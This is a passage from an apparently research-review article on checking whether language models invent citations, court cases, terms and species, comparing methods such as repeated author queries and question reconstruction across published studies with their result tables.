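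Jaccard similarity penalizes citations that shorten the author list, as many do. A correct citation that lists one of seven authors followed by "et al." would also score 0.14. A better measure, which Neralla and colleagues apply to database records, is the share of cited authors who appear in the other list. With this measure, the shortened citation scores 1 and the Switch Transformers citation scores 0.2.

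Smaller errors are harder to catch. Ansari describes a citation of "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" that named three of the paper's five authors and one person who was not an author. Even if the model recalled all five, the citation would score 0.75. A cut-off strict enough to flag it would also flag correct citations whenever the model forgot a coauthor.

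Neralla and colleagues' results suggest that authors are the best detail to compare. Where their tool could read the author names, their average similarity was only 8 out of 100, compared with 62 for titles. Venues helped little, and the tool could read them in only 44 of the references. The year differed from that of the closest real paper in 70 of the 82 references that had one. But the test included no correct citations, and it relied on a database, which is more reliable than a model's memory.

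The comparison works only if the model gives the right names. If the model that wrote the citation associates the wrong authors with the title, it may repeat them in all three sessions, and its answers would then match each other and the citation perfectly. The check should be more useful on a citation from a different model or a person. A mismatch doesn't show which list is wrong, so the next step is to look the paper up.

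Another kind of error pairs real authors with a title they never used. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his coauthors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". They wrote two well-known papers with similar titles, "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, but not this one. A model asked who wrote the invented paper would probably name Goodfellow's group, which would match the citation. Niimi thinks the model blended the records of several similar papers.

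A false reference can also enter the training data with all its details. Ansari traced one false citation in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of an earlier preprint, which contained exactly the same reference. Later versions corrected it. He infers that a language model learned the reference from the preprint, though someone could also have copied it by hand. If a model did learn it, its answers about the authors, year and venue could all be consistent and match the citation.

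*GhostCite* showed 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references in full and asked whether each was valid, with web search available. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Only ERNIE 4.5 got above 50%, and it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The references came from an audit of published papers, so they may have been unusually difficult. Even so, the result gives little reason to replace comparing names with a yes/no question.

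### Error patterns in four models

Zhao and colleagues describe four patterns in false and doubtful references from Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller open models. They give no counts, so it is unclear which pattern was most common.

In "author bricolage", a model combines surnames from the right field into a group that never wrote a paper together. Asking who wrote the paper may expose this if the title is also invented. If the title is real, a checker has to compare the names the model recalls with the cited ones.

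"Venue laundering" means attaching a real journal or conference to a title it never published. The venue makes the reference look respectable, and asking a model about it could make an invented reference seem even more real, because the model might name the same leading conference in every session if the title sounds like software engineering.

Some references had DOIs that looked valid but were not, and others had no DOI. Models often omitted the DOI when the prompt told them not to claim access to memorised training documents, so a missing DOI may reflect the instructions rather than the model's uncertainty about the work.

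In the last pattern, "title drift", the title is close to a real one but too different for the look-up to match. A model may answer any indirect query about such a title with the details of the real work, as with the operations research book that GPT-4 invented.

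## Court cases, terms, events and other things a model can invent

The author question works unusually well for references because a title usually identifies a single work, the work has a fixed list of authors that few people could guess, and anyone can easily check whether it exists. A court case, a species of beetle or a small-town festival may lack one or more of these advantages.

Agrawal and colleagues hoped their approach would extend to other things a model can invent, but they did not test this. By analogy with police interviews, they suggest asking a model several times for "notable, distinguishing details" about the thing and having a language model judge whether the answers are consistent.

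A question this broad may produce answers that are hard to compare. A model asked about Napoleon three times might mention his birth in Corsica the first time, his victory at Austerlitz the second and his exile on Saint Helena the third. All three answers are true, but they don't overlap. Three accounts of an invented general could differ in the same way without contradicting each other. Asking where the general was born makes the answers comparable, but someone has to find a suitable question for each kind of thing.

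Agrawal and colleagues were more worried about the labels. They warned that without the training data, it may be impossible to tell which things a model invented, and that even with the data it may be unclear.

Later researchers have often avoided this problem by inventing names themselves, checking that nobody uses them, and then asking models about them. This makes the labels more reliable, but a model might find these names easier or harder to recognise as invented than names it made up itself.

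### Court cases

Of the items in this section, court cases are the most like references. A case is named after its parties and has a citation that gives the volume and page where the decision is printed. Models invent cases too. Agrawal and colleagues mention a judge who sanctioned two New York lawyers for filing a brief with several cases that ChatGPT had made up.

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 13B about real US federal court decisions. They drew 5,000 decisions each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. All four models date from 2023, so the results describe an early generation.

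In one question, Dahl and colleagues asked the model directly whether a case was real. Every case in the main test was real, so a model could get a perfect score by always saying "yes". They therefore also asked about invented cases such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong", each with a plausible citation.

| Model | Real Supreme Court cases denied | Invented ones accepted | Real district court cases denied | Invented ones accepted |
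|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 17.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 66.1% | 0.1% | 96.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 5.4% | 17.1% | 1.6% | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.3% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 answered that nearly every district court case existed, whether it was real or invented. Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 2 have the opposite bias and tend to deny that any case exists. Their own figures don't support this very well, because GPT-4 denied only a fifth of the real Supreme Court cases but all of the invented ones.

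For a single yes/no answer, the AUC is (1 + share of real cases accepted − share of invented cases accepted) / 2. For GPT-4 on Supreme Court cases, this is (1 + 0.796 − 0) / 2, or about 0.90. Agrawal and colleagues report a similar AUC, 0.887, for an earlier version of GPT-4 with the bare question about titles.

This estimate may be too high, because the study counted a refusal to answer as correct for both real and invented cases, though it reports that refusals were generally rare. The invented cases may also have been easy to spot, since people, not the model, made them up. Llama 2's result also depended on the prompt. When the prompt began with three worked examples, Llama 2 denied that any of the real cases existed.

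### Why courts and judges are easy to guess

The closest equivalents to asking who wrote a paper are asking which court decided a case and which judge wrote the opinion. The table shows how often GPT-4 got the court, the judge and the citation wrong when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
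| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49.0% | 82.9% |
| What is its citation? | 62.1% | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 95.4% | 92.2% |

GPT-4 made no mistakes about which cases came from the Supreme Court because the prompt included the citation, and the series cited, *U.S. Reports*, contains only Supreme Court decisions. An invented case with a *U.S. Reports* citation would probably get the same answer in every session and therefore a perfect agreement score.

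The other two series cover more courts. The *Federal Reporter* covers 13 courts of appeals, so two guesses made at random would name the same court about 8% of the time. The *Federal Supplement* covers 94 district courts, which lowers the figure to about 1%. But a model's guesses are unlikely to be random, since Dahl and colleagues found that models named the best-known courts and judges too often. The parties can also give clues, since a lawsuit against a city points to the courts in that region.

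Two sessions can also name the same judge by chance, because there are few to choose from. Today's Supreme Court has nine justices, and the volume number in a citation shows roughly when the Court decided the case, which narrows the choice to those serving at the time. If a model guessed evenly among nine justices, two sessions would agree 11% of the time. If it named one justice half the time and spread the rest evenly over the other eight, they would agree 28% of the time. Llama 2 did name Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean. The full author list of a paper by three or four people is much harder to guess.

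Dahl and colleagues asked each question ten more times at temperature 1, counted how often the answers matched the one given at temperature 0, and reported the average gap between this match rate and the model's accuracy. For GPT-4 on Supreme Court opinions, accuracy was about 20% and the gap was 44 percentage points. Since the models were consistently overconfident, the match rate was higher than the accuracy, so GPT-4 repeated the same justice in roughly 64% of its answers.

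For citations of Supreme Court cases, the same calculation gives a match rate of 49% and an accuracy of 38%. GPT-4 repeated its answers less often for citations than for justices but was right almost twice as often, so a repeated citation is better evidence than a repeated justice that the model has learned about the case. To check a case, someone could give a model only the names of the parties and ask for the volume and page.

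This would still raise many false alarms, because GPT-4 gave the wrong citation for most real cases. Different cases can also share a name, so a model might give several citations that are all correct. And anyone who gets a citation this way can look it up.

Some of the other questions would make poor tests. "Did the court affirm or reverse the earlier decision?" has only two answers, so two sessions will agree at least half the time by chance. "Name a case that this opinion cites" can have dozens of correct answers, so even a model that had memorized the opinion might name a different case each time.

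### Contradictions where no database has the answer

Legal databases record who wrote an opinion, but they have no simple entry for checking a model's summary of the facts. For five questions that are hard to check this way, Dahl and colleagues asked a model each question twice at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two of the researchers also judged 100 pairs of answers by hand. GPT-4 agreed with them (kappa of 0.87 and 0.77) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.79).

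The table shows how often GPT-4 contradicted itself, based on 100 real cases from each level.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the facts behind the case? | 46% | 75% | 71% |
| How did it reach this court? | 47% | 66% | 73% |
| What happened to it afterwards? | 8% | 45% | 48% |
| What was the main legal question? | 57% | 81% | 76% |
| What did the court decide about the law? | 60% | 83% | 77% |

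If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but two answers that agree can both contain the same mistake. Dahl and colleagues therefore treat these figures as minimum error rates. The figures are minimums for the share of cases with at least one wrong answer. The minimum share of answers that are wrong is half as large, because a contradictory pair may contain only one wrong answer. If 60% of pairs contain a contradiction, at least 30% of all answers are wrong.

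The 8% in the table shows why agreement between a model's answers is weak evidence that they are correct. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 usually answered that the case had ended there, so its answers rarely contradicted each other. But the Supreme Court sends many cases back to lower courts, where they continue, so the true error rate is probably well above 8%.

Looking for contradictions solves the problem with broad questions, since two true accounts of Napoleon's life will not contradict each other even if they have no details in common. But two invented accounts might not contradict each other either. And a contradiction shows that an answer is wrong, but the case may still be real. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the facts of 71 out of 100 real district court cases, so a lawyer who rejected every case with contradictory answers would reject most of the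 real ones.

### Invented terms and events

A question about a detail implies that the thing exists, and models often accept this. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 about dissents that Supreme Court justices had not written, it accepted the false assumption 69% of the time.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested this kind of error with more than 60,000 invented names, which they made by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with "entermolecule", a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". Similarly, they made names such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and papers.

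The questions covered whether each invented thing existed, what its name meant, and when and where it originated. A language model then judged whether each response treated the invention as real. Six openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters treated inventions as real in 16.2% of responses to questions about existence and 33.4% of responses to questions about meaning. Across all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

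Jung and Gonen tested larger models on about 1,000 terms and 1,000 "entities", meaning particular events, works and places. The table includes Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS 20B, all from 2025. The percentages show how often each model treated an invented term or entity as real.

| Model | Kind of name | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
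| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Terms | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Entities | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Terms | 17.7% | 33.2% | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Entities | 22.3% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | Terms | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | Entities | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on terms when asked whether they existed than when asked what they meant. For entities, asking about existence had no advantage. All three models made the most errors on entities when asked about place, perhaps because names like "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" contain an obvious answer.

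These results give little evidence about indirect queries, because Jung and Gonen measured whether a model answered, not whether its repeated answers agreed. Suppose a model is asked in three separate sessions when the Melbourne festival began, and it answers 1987, 2004 and 2011. Jung and Gonen would count three errors, but comparing the dates would give an agreement score of 0 and correctly mark the festival as doubtful.

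Asking what a term means would probably work less well. Take the invented term "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could explain the term as a skin reaction to the drug in every session. The answers would then agree even though the term is invented.

*PHANTOMBENCH* therefore shows that asking directly about existence can work well, as it did for GPT-4 on references, but it does not show that indirect queries work badly. Comparing the two would require repeating the questions and scoring how well the answers agree.

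A useful check must also accept real things, and the results on this are less encouraging. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about invented names, rare real ones and common real ones. Across combinations of model, question and type of name, the refusal rates for invented and rare names had a correlation of 0.755, compared with only 0.322 for invented and common names. Models therefore treated rare real things much like invented ones. A check based on refusals would probably raise false alarms about rare things, which are also the hardest for a reader to verify elsewhere.

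A model can invent things even when it declines to answer. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 refusals and found that 11 contained a false claim about something related.

### Species, medicines and businesses

Invented names are easier to verify for things that have good registers, such as species and medicines. For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) mixed parts of real names to make up 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They checked the organism names against a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records and the medicine names against a list of 250,000 products.

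Bang and colleagues also had language models invent businesses, events and products, and checked these names with a web search. The models often recognised that names they had made up did not exist. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a model to check its own work, but these models had been told to invent names, unlike a model that makes up a reference while trying to be helpful. To make the test harder, the researchers also had two models invent names and a third combine them.

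All 13 models were more likely to treat the mixed names as real than the names of businesses, events and products. (The paper's table shows this clearly, although its text states the opposite at one point.) GPT-4o did so for 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the others, Claude 3 Sonnet for 60% and 13%, and Llama 3.1 405B, which did best, for 11% and 2%. Scientific names may be harder to reject because few people could list the species in a genus, and a new combination of Latin words looks much like a real one.

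Latin names can also make answers agree. One of the invented animals was "Penapis lusitanica". *Lusitanica* means "Portuguese", so a model asked where the animal lives could say Portugal every time. When asked about an invented plant called "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model replied that it belonged to the genus Koponeniella, which is just the first half of the name, and was native to Mexico. The second half probably suggested Mexico, because real plants called *brandegeei* are named after a botanist who collected there. The plant's average height would be harder to guess from its name, but a model might not know this for many real species either.

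Refusals are sometimes unrelated to what a model has learned. Bang and colleagues report that the Gemma models refused to give information about medicines, whether or not the medicines existed. Under the rule that a refusal counts as an overlap of 0, every real medicine would get an agreement score of 0.

### Working backwards from the answer

Another way to test an answer is to check whether a model can reconstruct the question from it. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) ask a model a question such as who acted in a certain film, then give a model the answer and ask it five times to reconstruct the question. The reconstructed questions should name the right film if the cast is correct, but are likely to name other films if the cast is invented.

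The model reconstructs the question five times, and the temperature rises with each attempt, from 0.6 to 0.92, so that the reconstructions vary. A separate program converts the original question and each reconstruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the reconstructions are to the original. If the average similarity is below 0.91, the method marks the answer as invented.

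Yehuda and colleagues tested this with questions about the casts of 3,000 films, who wrote 3,000 books and when they were published, and the capitals of 181 countries. GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2 answered the questions. Either the model that gave the answer or all three models together then reconstructed the question. The table compares both versions with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares repeated answers.

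| Model that answered | Films: same model | Films: three models | Films: SelfCheckGPT | Books: same model | Books: three models | Books: SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

When all three models reconstructed the question, working backwards had a higher AUC than SelfCheckGPT in every comparison. The advantage was small when only the model that answered did the reconstruction, and it disappeared for Llama 2 7B on books, so part of the improvement came from using other models. On capitals, working backwards was almost perfect for both Llama models, and GPT-3 made no errors to detect.

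In many of SelfCheckGPT's failures, the model had repeated the same wrong answer. Working backwards from the answer to the question can catch some of these errors, because a model that always gives a film the same wrong cast may connect those actors with a different film. But sometimes the invented answer leads back to the original question, and the check misses the error. Yehuda and colleagues found that using several models reduced this problem.

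The film results also depend on a strict definition of a wrong answer. The study counted a cast as invented if its overlap with the database list, measured by Jaccard similarity, was below 80%. The paper's list for *Jumanji* has 26 names. A model that correctly named only the seven best-known actors would score 7/26, or 27%, so its answer would count as invented. By this standard, Llama 2 7B invented 87% of its casts, but some of those answers may just have been short.

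Working backwards requires an answer that identifies one thing, as a film's cast or a capital city usually does. A judge's name doesn't identify a particular opinion if the judge wrote hundreds, and the same is true of a scientist with hundreds of papers. This method can also miss an answer that is only partly wrong, because a cast list with one false name still leads back to the right film.

For a book with one or two authors, asking what they wrote could complement asking who wrote it. GPT-4, for example, always credited its invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" to Hillier and Lieberman. If then asked which introductory textbook those two had written, the model would probably leave out "and Decision Making". The check would have to compare the titles word for word, because comparing their meanings might treat them as the same. Yehuda and colleagues asked only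 about real films, books and countries, so their results do not show how well the method would work on invented ones.

### Choosing a question for something without an author

As with references, the detail must be something models remember, be hard to guess and have a single right answer. The name must refer to only one thing, and the model must not refuse to answer. A register or a good search is also needed, at least for testing, to tell how often the method is wrong.

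The table suggests some questions that might meet these conditions. Apart from legal citations, none of the studies above tested them.

| Kind of thing | What the name may give away | Question to try | Where to check the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court case | The region, and sometimes the subject | What are the volume and page of its citation? | Legal databases |
| Technical term | The meaning, if it combines known words | Who introduced it, and in which work? | Glossaries, though none is complete |
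| Species | The genus, and sometimes the region | Who first described it? | Taxonomic databases |
| Medicine | Sometimes the type of drug | Which company first sold it? | Lists of approved medicines |
| Event | The kind of event, and often the place | On what exact date did it begin? | News archives, which miss small events |
| Business | The trade, and sometimes the city | Who founded it? | Company registers |
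| Film | The genre | Who directed it? | Film databases |

Each question has weaknesses. A few famous naturalists described many species, so a model could guess one of them repeatedly. People may disagree about who introduced a term, and a model may know the founder of a large company but not of a local café. Testing a question on a few real things about as obscure as the doubtful one would show whether the model can answer that kind of question.

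None of these four studies measures agreement about the details of invented people, places or products. *PHANTOMBENCH* and *HalluLens* use invented names but record only whether a model treats them as real. Yehuda and colleagues check answers for consistency but ask only about real things. Dahl and colleagues include invented cases, but only when asking whether a case exists.

The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could take 1,000 invented names and 1,000 rare real ones of the same kind, and ask a question about each in three sessions. They could then compare the AUC of the agreement scores with that of a direct query. The real names would have to be rare because models can easily tell famous things from invented ones. At six prompts per name, the indirect queries would take 12,000 prompts, far fewer than the 800,000-plus that Dahl and colleagues ran.
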